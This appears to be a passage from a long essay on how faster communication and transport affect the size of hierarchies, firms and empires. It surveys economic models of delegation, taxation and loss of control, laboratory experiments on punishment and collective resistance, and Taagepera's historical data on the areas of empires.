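A ruler can shorten the delay by stationing a guard in the province. Taxpayers who withhold their taxes then face punishment within days, however far away the capital is. But the guard's commander is also far from the capital, and he has soldiers of his own. Rearranging the condition for obedience gives the lowest daily pay that keeps him loyal:

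b ≥ g(1/δ^T − 1).

The table applies this to a commander who could gain 4 a day by rebelling, with δ at 0.99 and troops and messengers who travel 50 km a day.

| Distance from the capital | Lowest pay without a telegraph | Lowest pay with a telegraph |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1,700 km | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 km | 25.9 | 6.9 |

The ruler can afford to pay a distant commander enough to stay loyal if the commander collects taxes from enough people. Delegation can thus substitute for fast messages, but the pay needed rises exponentially with distance. The telegraph greatly reduces the pay that distant commanders need to stay loyal.

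*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes the Revelation Principle, under which a central authority can match any system of delegated decisions by collecting everyone's private information and sending out instructions, provided that communication and calculation are free, the authority can commit to a complete set of rules, and subordinates don't collude. Delegation can do better only when one of these conditions fails. Better communication could therefore remove middle managers from a hierarchy while adding members at the bottom.

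Collusion is a particular danger when a supervisor and a worker can talk privately. In a model by Jean Tirole that Mookherjee discusses, a worker bribes a supervisor to hide evidence that the job was easy, much as the producer in the earlier example paid the guard. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for the evidence and by giving the worker a smaller bonus for high output, so that the worker gains less from hiding it. But the smaller bonus also gives the worker less reason to work hard.

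### Taxes and armies

The size of a state also depends on what its ruler can tax. *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (Friedman, 1977) assumes that territory goes to whichever nation values it most as a source of revenue. According to the abstract, as quoted on the blog Isegoria, taxes on trade should then lead to large nations and taxes on land rent to small ones. Taxes on labour should lead to nations with closed borders or a uniform culture, because both make it harder for people to leave.

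A river with tolls shows why trade favours large states. Suppose the number of boats each day is 12 minus the total toll. A single ruler does best by charging 6, which brings in 36 from six boats. If three rulers each hold a stretch of the river, the Nash equilibrium is for each to charge 3. The total toll is then 9, so only three boats come and the rulers collect 27 between them. Each ignores the revenue that a higher toll takes from the other two. Uniting the river under one ruler raises revenue by a third and lowers the total toll.

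Land can't move away from a tax in this way, so dividing it among several rulers loses no revenue, and small states may have less trouble collecting the tax. Friedman's argument therefore supports the growth claim where better transport makes trade the main source of revenue. Where rulers mainly tax labour, better transport could help their subjects leave, as it helped the followers of greedy leaders in Powers and Lehmann's model.

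Ronald Findlay, in *Towards A Model of Territorial Expansion and the Limits of Empire* (1994), considered the cost of conquest. A tribe divides its N people into L workers and A soldiers. The soldiers hold a circle of land around the tribe's home, whose radius r(A) grows more and more slowly as the army gets larger. Output depends on labour and territory. An extra soldier adds land but takes a worker away from it, so output is highest when

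the extra output from one more worker = the extra output from the land that one more soldier wins.

If, for example, labour and land are equally important in production and territory grows with the square root of the army, the tribe does best with a third of its people in the army. If new farming methods then reduce the importance of land from one-half to one-third, the best share falls to a fifth, and the territory shrinks by 23%. Findlay therefore concludes that better production technology has an ambiguous effect on the size of an empire. Manufacturing usually increases the output lost for each soldier, who could be working in a factory, but it can also supply the army with better weapons.

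Findlay doesn't model communication separately, but one could add it by assuming that better roads and messages let an army of a given size hold a wider circle. In the example, a 10% longer radius adds 21% more territory with the same size of army. But r(A) depends on the tribe's strength relative to its neighbours, who can learn too. Steppe nomads adopted iron weapons through contact with China, and Germanic tribes learned Roman methods, partly by serving in the Roman army. If both sides get the same roads and telegraphs, the border may not move.

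When Findlay replaces the scattered neighbours with a second empire, each side chooses the size of its army in response to the other's. Under his assumptions, the two reach a stable balance of power with a border between them. The richer side does not necessarily hold more land, since a wealthy manufacturing state may have little use for it. Better communication could strengthen both empires and still leave the world multipolar, with several top-level powers.

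An empire can also have more than one stable size. If the first soldiers win little land and later ones win more, a small army and a large one may both be equilibria. Between those sizes, expansion isn't worthwhile until the army is large enough. Findlay suggests that exceptional leaders got the Arabs, the Mongols under Genghis Khan and the Zulus under Shaka past such a threshold. A small improvement in communication might therefore have no effect for centuries, or might set off a rapid conquest.

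### Public goods, disagreement and trade

Economists in the tradition of Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore ask what size of state would suit its inhabitants. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, describes a trade-off between economies of scale and differences in what people want. A larger population can share the cost of courts, defence and other public goods, and one person's use of them often leaves as much for everyone else. But all citizens have to live under the same laws and foreign policy, and people in a larger state usually disagree more about what these should be.

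Foreign trade changes this trade-off because a state's market need not end at its borders. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, work out the effect in a model where goods move freely within a country but some are lost in crossing a border. Let S be a country's share of the world and ω a measure of openness that runs from 0, when there is no foreign trade, to 1, when borders add no costs. The market open to the country is in effect

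S + ω(1 − S).

| Openness (ω) | Market of a country with 1% of the world | Market of a country with 20% of the world | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 28% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Even a little openness removes most of the large country's advantage. Suppose each person's net benefit is the size of the market minus S², the loss from disagreement. The best size is then S = (1 − ω)/2, which is half the world without foreign trade, a quarter at an openness of 0.5, and 5% at 0.9. The example leaves out public goods, whose shared costs would keep the best size above zero even under complete free trade.

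Some evidence fits this account. Alesina and colleagues point out that Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 inhabitants, had the highest income per person in the world in 2000. Spolaore reports more systematic evidence that a country's size affects its economic performance more when the country is less open to trade. This supports the claim that small states can prosper under free trade, but it doesn't show that openness caused any particular state to break up.

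Small states also have more reason to keep trade open, so two kinds of world can sustain themselves. In one, states are large because trade is restricted, and they restrict trade because they are large enough to manage without it. In the other, many small states depend on one another's markets. Defence and the ambitions of rulers can favour large states even when trade is free. Rulers may want more territory whether or not it benefits the inhabitants.

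Cheaper transport could favour larger states if there are tariffs between them, and smaller states if they trade freely. When moving goods is prohibitively expensive, people trade little and a border makes little difference to them. Once ships and railways make long-distance trade profitable, a tariff stops trade that would otherwise take place, so removing the border by merging two states becomes more valuable. States that agree to trade freely get most of that benefit without merging.

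Li and Zhang (2017), in *International Geopolitics*, add geography. In their model, places along a line choose which neighbours to form a state with, weighing how much easier trade is within the state against how much harder the state is to govern. As foreign trade becomes easier, the places within a state have less in common, and this happens sooner near the middle of the line, where the rest of the world is closer. Li and Zhang also found that states farther from the geographic centre of the world's land tend to be larger. This is consistent with the model, though remote states could be large for other reasons, such as sparse populations.

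States may also shrink and then grow as the economy steadily becomes more productive. Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2019), in *Political Geography and Pre-Industrial Development*, assume that a ruler's control weakens with distance and that secure laws become more valuable as productivity rises. Places on the edge of a large kingdom gain independence first, because they can combine secure laws with control over a small area. When good government becomes valuable enough, larger states can pay for the officials and soldiers to provide it across a wide territory, and they absorb the city states. The historical record, discussed later, can be used to test whether better communication had a more consistent effect.

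### Orders that pass through many levels

Firms and government offices can run into limits on their size even when all their members are in the same building. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) attributes the limit to loss of control, the share of a superior's intentions that disappears as orders and reports pass through the levels. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. A drawing of an owl turned into a recognisable cat after 18 people had copied it.

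Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, illustrate how losses accumulate as an instruction passes down a hierarchy. If 90% of an instruction gets from the top manager to a middle manager, and 95% of that reaches the worker, the worker receives 85.5% of the original.

A hierarchy can have fewer levels if each manager has more subordinates, but each subordinate then gets less attention. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* finds that if the aim is to minimise the total cost of wages and slow decisions, managers near the bottom should usually have more subordinates than those near the top. The difference shrinks as speed becomes more important.

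In the simplest version of Williamson's model, each manager directs s people and each subordinate carries out a share a of the superior's intentions. A firm with n levels has s^(n−1) production workers, who produce (as)^(n−1) units. The table gives the most profitable size for an invented example in which each manager directs 10 people, each unit of output sells for 3, production workers earn 1 and pay doubles at every higher level.

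| Control kept at each step | Most profitable number of levels | Production workers | Control left at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 85% | 6 | 100,000 | 44% |
| 90% | 9 | 100 million | 43% |

Raising control from 80% to 90% at each step makes the most profitable size 100,000 times larger. The firm adds levels until about half of the top manager's intentions are again lost on the way down. As control approaches 100%, this size grows without limit. This is a very strong form of the claim that better communication makes hierarchies larger, but it assumes that the firm can always find more workers and customers at the same wages and prices.

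Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are more pessimistic. In their simulation, a manager with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers then make her information worse. Control suddenly collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when they ran longer. Better communication could only postpone the collapse. However, the collapse did not occur in an earlier version of the simulation, in which the answers worsened in proportion to the questions. It appeared when they assumed that poor questions do more than proportional damage. A manager who can check facts independently might also escape the cycle.

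### Supervisors who supervise supervisors

Loss of control can also come from people who understand their orders but prefer not to follow them. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) asked in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* whether shirking by itself limits a firm's size. As Mookherjee explains, the answer depends on whether workers know when someone is watching them.

A supervisor can keep several people working by checking each of them occasionally without warning. Suppose an owner can supervise 10 workers, who each work 80% of the time, produce 80 and cost 50 in wages. Her profit is 300. She could instead supervise 10 supervisors, who also cost 50 each. Because they too work 80% of the time, each can watch 8 workers, so the firm has 80 workers and a profit of 1,900. Adding another level gives it 640 workers and a profit of 14,700. The owner can add levels indefinitely,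 since supervising a supervisor is no harder than supervising a worker.

If people know exactly when someone is watching, they work only at those times. Keeping ten people at work for half the week then takes ten supervisors for half the week, and those supervisors need just as much supervision themselves. The owner eventually has to supply all of this time, so the firm can't grow past a certain size. In this model, unpredictable surveillance allows unlimited growth. A camera that might be on at any moment could help sustain a large hierarchy more than a weekly report would.

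Economists disagree about how far to trust this result. Mookherjee reports that it still holds under several changes to the model, including one where the owner can't directly observe supervisors' effort. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. The model leaves out honest mistakes, which limit a hierarchy's size in Williamson's model even when everyone is willing to obey.

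Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the two approaches by multiplying the firm's output by the effort at every level. If nobody works at more than 95% of full effort, output is at most 60% of its potential with ten levels and at most 8% with 50, so the firm must stop growing at some point. If people can work at full effort, the limit disappears.

Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why a manager's laziness should reduce output beyond its effect on the people below. Lazy managers might do this if their job were to make decisions or coordinate departments, but the model doesn't include those tasks. Mookherjee concludes that economists still lack a good model of how supervision and collusion determine a firm's size. The assumption that losses accumulate across levels is plausible for messages but much less certain for incentives.

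### Who needs to know what

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000) explains hierarchies as a way to save the expense of teaching everyone everything. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists. If each worker faces one problem a day and can't solve a share x of these problems, and each question takes a fraction h of a specialist's day, one specialist can help 1/(hx) workers.

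The model distinguishes technology that makes it easier to ask someone who knows, such as a telephone, from technology that makes it easier to find out for oneself, such as a searchable manual. An invented example with ten kinds of problem shows the difference. The most common kind makes up half of all problems, the next a quarter, and so on. Solving a problem is worth 1, and the specialist has learned to solve all ten kinds. The table shows the arrangement that produces the most per person after subtracting the cost of learning.

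| Situation | Time per question | Daily cost of learning one kind | Kinds each worker learns | Problems sent up | Workers per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 days | 0.03 | 3 | 12.5% | 20 |
| Cheaper communication | 0.08 days | 0.03 | 1 | 50% | 25 |
| Cheaper knowledge | 0.4 days | 0.01 | 5 | 3% | 80 |

Each specialist can help more workers when either communication or learning becomes easier. Easier communication leads workers to learn less and send four times as many problems to specialists, who then make more of the decisions, while easier learning lets workers solve nearly every problem themselves. If knowledge took almost no effort to acquire, everyone could learn all ten kinds and would hardly need specialists.

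Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg found a similar contrast in an economy where people differ in skill. In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006), making knowledge easier to acquire and making communication easier have opposite effects on organisation and wage inequality. In a later survey, *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (2014), they argue that better communication lets the most capable experts direct more people, which raises the experts' pay and makes their subordinates' knowledge less valuable. Data from firms, discussed later, provide a test of these predictions.

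A specialist who answers questions doesn't necessarily have power over the people who ask them. A company's help desk solves problems for its managers but can't fire them. Garicano's model explains why knowledge might collect at the top, but not why the people there would control rewards and punishments. One possible reason is that workers who have learned only a small part of the job find it hard to leave and work alone.

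### When better communication makes hierarchies smaller

In these models, better communication makes a hierarchy larger if its growth is limited mainly by the centre's inability to hear reports, give accurate orders or watch its subordinates, and if rivals gain less from the same technology. Better transport has the same effect when it brings in more revenue from trade or moves troops faster. Either improvement makes a hierarchy smaller if it lets people get from outside what they once needed the hierarchy for, such as a large market or expert knowledge, or if it makes leaving easier.

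The effect of better communication can also reverse when subordinates use the new technology to talk to each other. Suppose a telegraph connects the ruler to four governors, who can also use it to plan a revolt together. The governors live in different directions from the capital, all at the same distance. Each gets 1 a day for obeying and would gain another 1 by rebelling, and δ is 0.99. The ruler has one army, which marches 50 km a day, always wins, and must pass through the capital to get from one province to another.

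If a governor rebels alone, the army can deter him at up to 3,400 km from the capital, as before. If all four rebel together and each is equally likely to be the army's first target, some of them will enjoy their gains for much longer. The joint revolt is unprofitable only if the provinces are within 950 km of the capital. Without a telegraph, the ruler could hold governors who could not coordinate at up to 1,700 km.

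The ruler can recover the full 3,400 km by announcing the order in which the army will attack rebellious provinces, just as the tyrant in Basu's Incarceration Game threatened to jail the oldest protesters first. With four governors, the chain of reasoning has only four steps, and the ruler can announce the order over the same telegraph.

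## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs, works out which outcomes are equilibria, and sees whether people reach them. The researcher can also measure the effect of communication by letting some groups exchange messages while others play the same game without them. The drawback is that these experiments are small. Most of those described here put three to twelve people, usually students, in a group for an hour or two and paid them according to their decisions. The groups had at most two levels of hierarchy, and participants did not risk prison.

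### Moving to where people punish

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, tested whether people would choose to join a community where members could punish each other. Its 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. In each round, participants chose between a community with punishment and one without. They then received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to a project, which multiplied the tokens by 1.6 and shared them equally within the community. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In the community with punishment, members could spend each of these to remove three tokens from someone or to give someone one. Before choosing again, everyone saw the average earnings in each community.

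If players care only about their own earnings and reason backwards from the last round, nobody should punish or contribute, and everyone should earn 40 tokens a round. If everyone contributed everything, they would each earn 52.

The results were much closer to 52. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. The table compares the original figures with the range across the new laboratories.

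| | Original | Seven replications |
|---|---|---|
| Chose punishment in round 1 | 37% | 53–69% |
| Chose punishment in round 30 | 93% | 64–97% |
| Tokens contributed in round 30, with punishment | 19.3 | 10.7–19.8 |
| Tokens contributed in round 30, without punishment | 3.2 | 1.3–3.4 |
| Earnings in round 30, with punishment | 51.4 | 42.6–50.6 |
| Earnings in round 30, without punishment | 41.9 | 40.8–42.0 |

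Five laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the community with punishment didn't earn significantly more in the last round, and in Oxford only 64% of participants chose it.

The advantage took time to appear. In the original experiment, members of the community with punishment earned less than the others before round 5 (36.7 tokens against 42.6) and more afterwards. Punishment was expensive until people had learned to contribute. Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors, but this was enough to produce the advantage.

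This supports Tegmark's idea that people accept enforcement because they profit from it. But everyone in the community had the same power to punish, so there was no hierarchy.

### Paying for a police force

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model by Sigmund and colleagues in which people who pay into a shared punishment fund take over once the fund also fines those who don't pay into it. Participants chose between punishing others themselves and paying into such a fund.

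The experiment had 20 groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out and take €0.40, or join a project and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The project multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among those who had joined. In eight groups, players could also pay €0.50 in advance for what the instructions called the police, which took €1 from each non-contributor for every player who had paid. They could also punish individually after seeing the contributions, paying €0.50 per non-contributor to take €1 from each.

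In the last 15 of 25 rounds, players who contributed but didn't punish faced the same fines as non-contributors. Over the last ten rounds, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5% of the time on average, and individual punishment almost disappeared. Once everyone was paying, a player who stopped would have saved €0.50 and lost €4, so nobody could gain by stopping alone.

If everyone contributed and nobody had to pay for punishment, each player would gain €1.05 a round. The model predicted that paying for the police would lower this to €0.55. In the six groups that had only the police, earnings fell by about a third, to about €0.51, when the fines for not paying began. The players would have been better off if they could have kept contributing without the police, but they made only yes-or-no decisions and couldn't negotiate this. The experiment therefore confirms that paying for an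 expensive enforcer can be a Nash equilibrium, but it didn't test whether the arrangement would last if the players could talk to each other.

The model was less accurate about individual punishment. It predicted that most players would use it when it was the only kind available, but in the six groups with this option, a majority used it in only 27% of the later rounds. Since almost everyone contributed, there was usually nobody to punish.

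The police in this experiment were also a rule that the researchers applied automatically, so they couldn't take bribes, keep the money or decide that punishing wasn't worth the trouble. Those are the problems that Hurwicz and the models of enforcers are about.

### A person as the enforcer

Guy Grossman and Delia Baldassarri put a person in charge of punishment in an experiment with 1,541 farmers from 50 communities in Uganda, reported in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (2012). The farmers belonged to associations that sell crops in bulk to get a better price. Each member is tempted to sell instead to a middleman, who collects the crop at the farm and pays cash, but if too many do so, the association loses its bargaining power.

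The farmers played in groups of about ten. In each round they received 10 coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally. Some groups played six rounds without punishment. In others, a farmer chosen by lottery or secret ballot became the monitor after two rounds. The monitor could pay one coin to take three from a player, but received nothing from the pot and so gained nothing by punishing.

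Monitors fined about 2.5 players in their first round and 1.5 in their last, although a selfish monitor would never punish. Farmers with a randomly chosen monitor gave 15% more than those without one, and farmers with an elected monitor gave 25% more. Most of the increase appeared before the monitors had punished anyone, so the farmers expected them to punish.

The fine was too small to explain all of the giving. With about ten players, a farmer gets back roughly a fifth of each coin he gives, so he would gain from giving at most a little under four coins to avoid a sure fine of three. Farmers with a monitor gave about five of their ten coins on average, and those without one also gave a good deal.

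Elections also made punishment more effective. Farmers fined by a randomly chosen monitor gave 0.57 coins more in the next round, while those fined by an elected monitor gave almost a full coin more. Elected monitors were only slightly stricter, if at all, than randomly chosen ones who had faced similar contributions. Voters tended to pick richer, better-educated men, but these traits didn't predict how much people gave. Grossman and Baldassarri conclude that elections made the monitors' authority more legitimate. Farmers may also have expected elected monitors to be stricter, which could explain the higher contributions in the first round but not the stronger response to actual fines.

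Outside the game, members who saw their association's manager as legitimate were more likely to sell through it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the game resembles the farmers' real problem. The farmers couldn't dismiss the monitor or refuse to have one, so the game didn't test whether they would keep a bad monitor or do without one.

Other experiments let people create the position themselves. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let group members transfer their power to punish to someone else. In groups that couldn't transfer this power, punishment failed to stop free-riding. Groups that could transfer it sustained cooperation, because contributors who didn't want to punish gave their power to people who did. This is the closest laboratory counterpart to Tegmark's account of how hierarchies begin.

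Groups can also settle on an enforcer without discussing it. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found that members left punishment to whoever could do it most easily, even if that person lost money by punishing. The strongest member was a focal point, much like the commander in Basu's battalion example.

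By contrast, people in an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon handed power to an elected leader only when they could talk first. When the rules required an election, groups mostly chose leaders who made everyone contribute fully, and they replaced those who didn't. But in some groups, a bare majority used its leader to exploit everyone else. Communication among equals can therefore help create a hierarchy, which is some evidence against the idea that it mainly helps people resist one.

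A single enforcer may also save resources without producing more cooperation. In *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*, an experiment with solitary punishers, one punisher raised cooperation as much as letting everyone punish, and the group earned more. Some people also punish those who contributed, and a working paper by the economist Ernst Fehr reports that this almost stopped when judges decided whom to punish. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* found the same with a single punisher when information about contributions was unreliable, but cooperation didn't increase, which suggests that an enforcer who can't tell who cheated is of limited use.

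### How to pay an enforcer

In the models, an enforcer works for a tax or a share of what the group produces. Experiments suggest that the form of payment matters. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid outsiders to punish selfish behaviour. The people who were punished then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that people normally take punishment as a sign that they have broken a norm, but not if the punisher profits from it. The groups didn't foresee the problem and chose to reward severe punishment, which reduced their own welfare.

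An experiment in Liberia had a similar result. According to the review *Punishment*, punishment by leaders there increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee for the job, but not when they gained from the punishment itself.

*Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, the experiment mentioned earlier, used a different incentive. Followers could send money to a leader, who kept whatever he didn't spend on punishment. Leaders who punished both non-contributors and followers who sent no money got more cooperation and support than other leaders, and earned more. These results would be consistent if people tolerate an enforcer paid from a tax but resent one paid from fines. The guard in the producer's example earned a wage, which is more like the tax.

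### Resisting a leader who divides his subjects

The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied the opposite problem, in which subjects try to stop a leader from exploiting them. Their collective resistance game, based on a model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, has a leader and two subjects. The leader can leave both subjects alone, take from both, or take from one and give the other a small share. The subjects then decide separately whether to resist. Resistance succeeds only if both resist, and each subject who resists loses 1 whether or not it succeeds.

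| Leader's choice | Payoffs if nobody resists (leader, subject A, subject B) | Payoffs if both resist |
|---|---|---|
| Takes from neither | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A and shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the leader takes from both subjects, each can raise their payoff from 2 to 7 if they resist together, so they only need to trust each other to resist. When the leader takes from A alone, B gets 9 by doing nothing and 7 by helping A, so a selfish B never helps, and A has no reason to resist alone. This divide-and-rule strategy gives the leader less than taking from both, but it is stable even against a joint deviation by the two subjects because B would lose by resisting.

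Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that in a single round, leaders took from neither subject 7% of the time when subjects couldn't send messages, and between 25% and 37% of the time when they could, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's choice. If subjects are selfish, communication should make no difference in a single round, because B's promise to help wouldn't be believable. Subjects sent different messages when leaders could see them, and leaders used those messages to decide whom to target.

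Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, then combined messages with repetition. They had 522 participants at universities in the United States and Australia, including those from two sets of sessions in the earlier study. Each subject could privately tell the other whether they intended to resist, but the message wasn't binding. The table shows average results after the first 20 periods. Joint resistance is the share of divide-and-rule attempts that both subjects resisted, and exploitation is the share of periods in which the leader took from anyone.

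| How long groups stayed together | Joint resistance without messages | With messages | Exploitation without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 7% | 15% | 93% | 75% |
| 8 periods | 8% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| 8 periods on average, with an uncertain end | 10% | 27% | 88% | 53% |
| 50 periods | 14% | 22% | 67% | 44% |

On average, messages roughly doubled joint resistance in most versions and reduced exploitation in all of them, but results varied widely between sessions. In the 50-period version with messages, joint resistance reached 89% in one session and at most 15% in each of the other five.

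Repetition alone prevented less exploitation than it could in theory. In the version with an uncertain end, the group continued with a probability of 7/8 after each period, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.875. In Weingast's theory, a factor above 0.25 is enough for an equilibrium without exploitation, in which the subjects always defend each other. But people rarely reached that equilibrium, and leaders still exploited someone in 88% of periods when there were no messages.

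One reason is that the leader can also use repetition. If B helps A in one period, the leader can take from B in the next and reward A. In the eight-period games where exploitation mostly continued, nine leaders faced resistance from B alone in the first period, and eight of them then targeted B. To test whether this threat discouraged resistance, Cason and Mui ran sessions in which the subjects swapped labels at random every period, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. Joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%, more than messages had produced in games of the same length.

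The leader's knowledge therefore matters as much as the subjects' ability to talk to each other. A communication system that lets subjects coordinate but also shows the leader who resists could leave the leader no worse off. This fits the distinction between horizontal and vertical communication. The effect is causal here because the researchers controlled who could see what.

The favoured subject's message mattered more than the victim's. The two resisted together between 48% and 70% of the time when both had said they would resist, but at most 4% of the time when only the victim had. Victims have every reason to call for help, so their messages are little evidence of whether the favoured subject will help them.

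Free-form conversation had a larger effect. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), it raised successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%. Victims started the conversation more quickly and argued harder, while favoured subjects more often proposed giving in. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each player with a group. Resistance and exploitation rates stayed the same, and communication still helped.

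These experiments show that talk can restrain a leader, but the leader could never lose his position and began the next period with the same powers even after successful resistance. Resisting also carried little risk. A favoured subject who resisted alone lost one point out of nine, plus whatever the leader took later, whereas a failed conspirator in a real dictatorship may lose his life. With only two subjects, each needed just one ally. The results don't show how the effect of messages would change among a million subjects, or with officers between them and the ruler.

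### Coalitions in unequal networks

Sociologists have studied coalitions in networks where some people have better bargaining positions than others. Suppose Carol can divide 24 points with either Ann or Bob, but can make only one deal. Ann and Bob can deal only with her. If both ask for 12, each has an even chance of a deal and gets 6 on average. Ann does better by asking for 11, which she is then sure to get, but Bob can respond by asking for 10. They each gain by undercutting the other until both ask for 2, which leaves Carol with 22. Ann and Bob are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but Carol isn't because nobody can replace her.

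If Ann and Bob bargain as one and share what they get, they no longer have a reason to undercut each other. The theory therefore predicts that a coalition of people in weak positions will reduce the inequality, while a coalition of people in strong positions will change little, since they have no such dilemma to solve. Experiments on weak coalitions, strong coalitions and contests between them strongly supported these predictions.

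The experiments assumed that coalitions could hold together once formed, but in the models of ruling groups, this is the main difficulty. The weak coalitions also couldn't target one opponent while still dealing with the others, as a union can when it strikes against one employer at a time. Real subordinates may have this tactic, which the participants lacked, but they also have more opportunities to betray each other.

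### Beliefs about other people

Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2023), in *Republic of beliefs*, tested Basu's view that a law works by changing what people expect of each other. They studied harassment bribes, which officials demand for services that people are already entitled to, and laws that punish the official and the person who pays differently. They concluded that an anti-corruption law may not be enough to move people to a better equilibrium, especially in developing countries where enforcement often fails.

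Basu would expect this, since a citizen who thinks officials will ignore the law has little reason to rely on it. But the result also fits a simpler theory, that weak enforcement deters fewer people because it makes punishment less likely. To distinguish between the two, a researcher would have to change participants' beliefs about one another while keeping the real chance of punishment the same.

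Basu's Incarceration Game also depends on how many steps ahead people reason. The economist Rosemarie Nagel measured this in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Players chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won a prize. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, they all choose 0. Someone who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, will choose 33, and someone who expects others to choose 33 will choose 22. The average first guess was about 37, and most people seemed to reason no more than two steps ahead.

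If citizens reasoned only that far, the tyrant's threat to jail the ten oldest protesters would keep 20 out of 10 million people at home. In Basu's smaller example, with ten groups of 100, two groups would stay at home and the other 800 people would still protest. But guesses in Nagel's game fell towards zero as people played again, so a threat that fails the first time might work on citizens who have seen the ruler carry it out.

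## The historical record of states and empires

Unlike laboratory groups, states and empires have ruled millions of people for centuries, and researchers can compare their sizes with the speed of messages over the past 5,000 years. But faster messengers were not randomly assigned to empires, so history is weaker evidence of cause and effect than laboratory experiments are.

### The largest empires since 3000 BC

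The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of more than 100 empires and states. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) describes his method. He worked mostly from maps in historical atlases, using either a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an outline, or a grid of squares. He counted a territory from the date when it began to pay tribute without interruption until its autonomy had noticeably begun to grow. He expected errors of about 10%. He acknowledged that area is a poor guide to power, but thought any figures for the power of ancient empires would be guesses.

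The table gives the largest state at selected dates. The last column is its share of the world's dry land, excluding Antarctica.

| Date | Largest state | Area (million sq km) | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | Upper Egypt | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1300 BC | Egypt | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| 700 BC | Assyria | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 500 BC | Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| AD 100 | Han China | 6.5 | 5% |
| 750 | Muslim caliphate | 11 | 8% |
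| 1200 | Jurchen (northern China) | 2.3 | 2% |
| 1300 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
| 1400 | Timur's empire | 4.0 | 3% |
| 1600 | Russia | 6.0 | 5% |
| 1800 | Russia | 17 | 13% |
| 1925 | British Empire | 34 | 26% |
| 1975 | Soviet Union | 22.5 | 17% |

Taagepera identified three sudden increases. He attributed the first, around 2800 BC, to the rise of cities; the second, around 600 BC, to better ways of delegating power; and the third, around AD 1600, to faster communication.

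Between the first two increases, no empire exceeded 1.3 million square kilometres. A circle of that size has a radius of about 650 km, or roughly a week's journey for a messenger on horseback without fresh horses. Taagepera suggested that control faded beyond that distance because a ruler who gave power to a governor had no reliable way to take it back. The Persians then divided their empire into provinces run by officials with defined roles, and its radius reached about 1,300 km. Relay stations with fresh horses sped up their messages, but Taagepera thought that the Persians could also control places more days of travel away than earlier empires could.

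Only the third of Taagepera's causes is a change in communication, and its timing fits poorly. He wrote that long-distance messages sped up little until the telegraph, more than two centuries after 1600. He attributed the start of European expansion to a lead in technology, which let Europeans conquer people faster than those people could acquire the same weapons and methods.

Taagepera has since given messages a larger role. *From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) divides history into the ages of runners, riders and engineers, with the breaks now at about 600 BC and AD 1800. It relates the growth of empires to both message speed and skill in delegation. *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)*, another chapter of the same book, attributes Persia's growth to its horse relays, helped by a system that split power within each province. Such a split makes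 revolt harder because a governor has to win over a colleague first.

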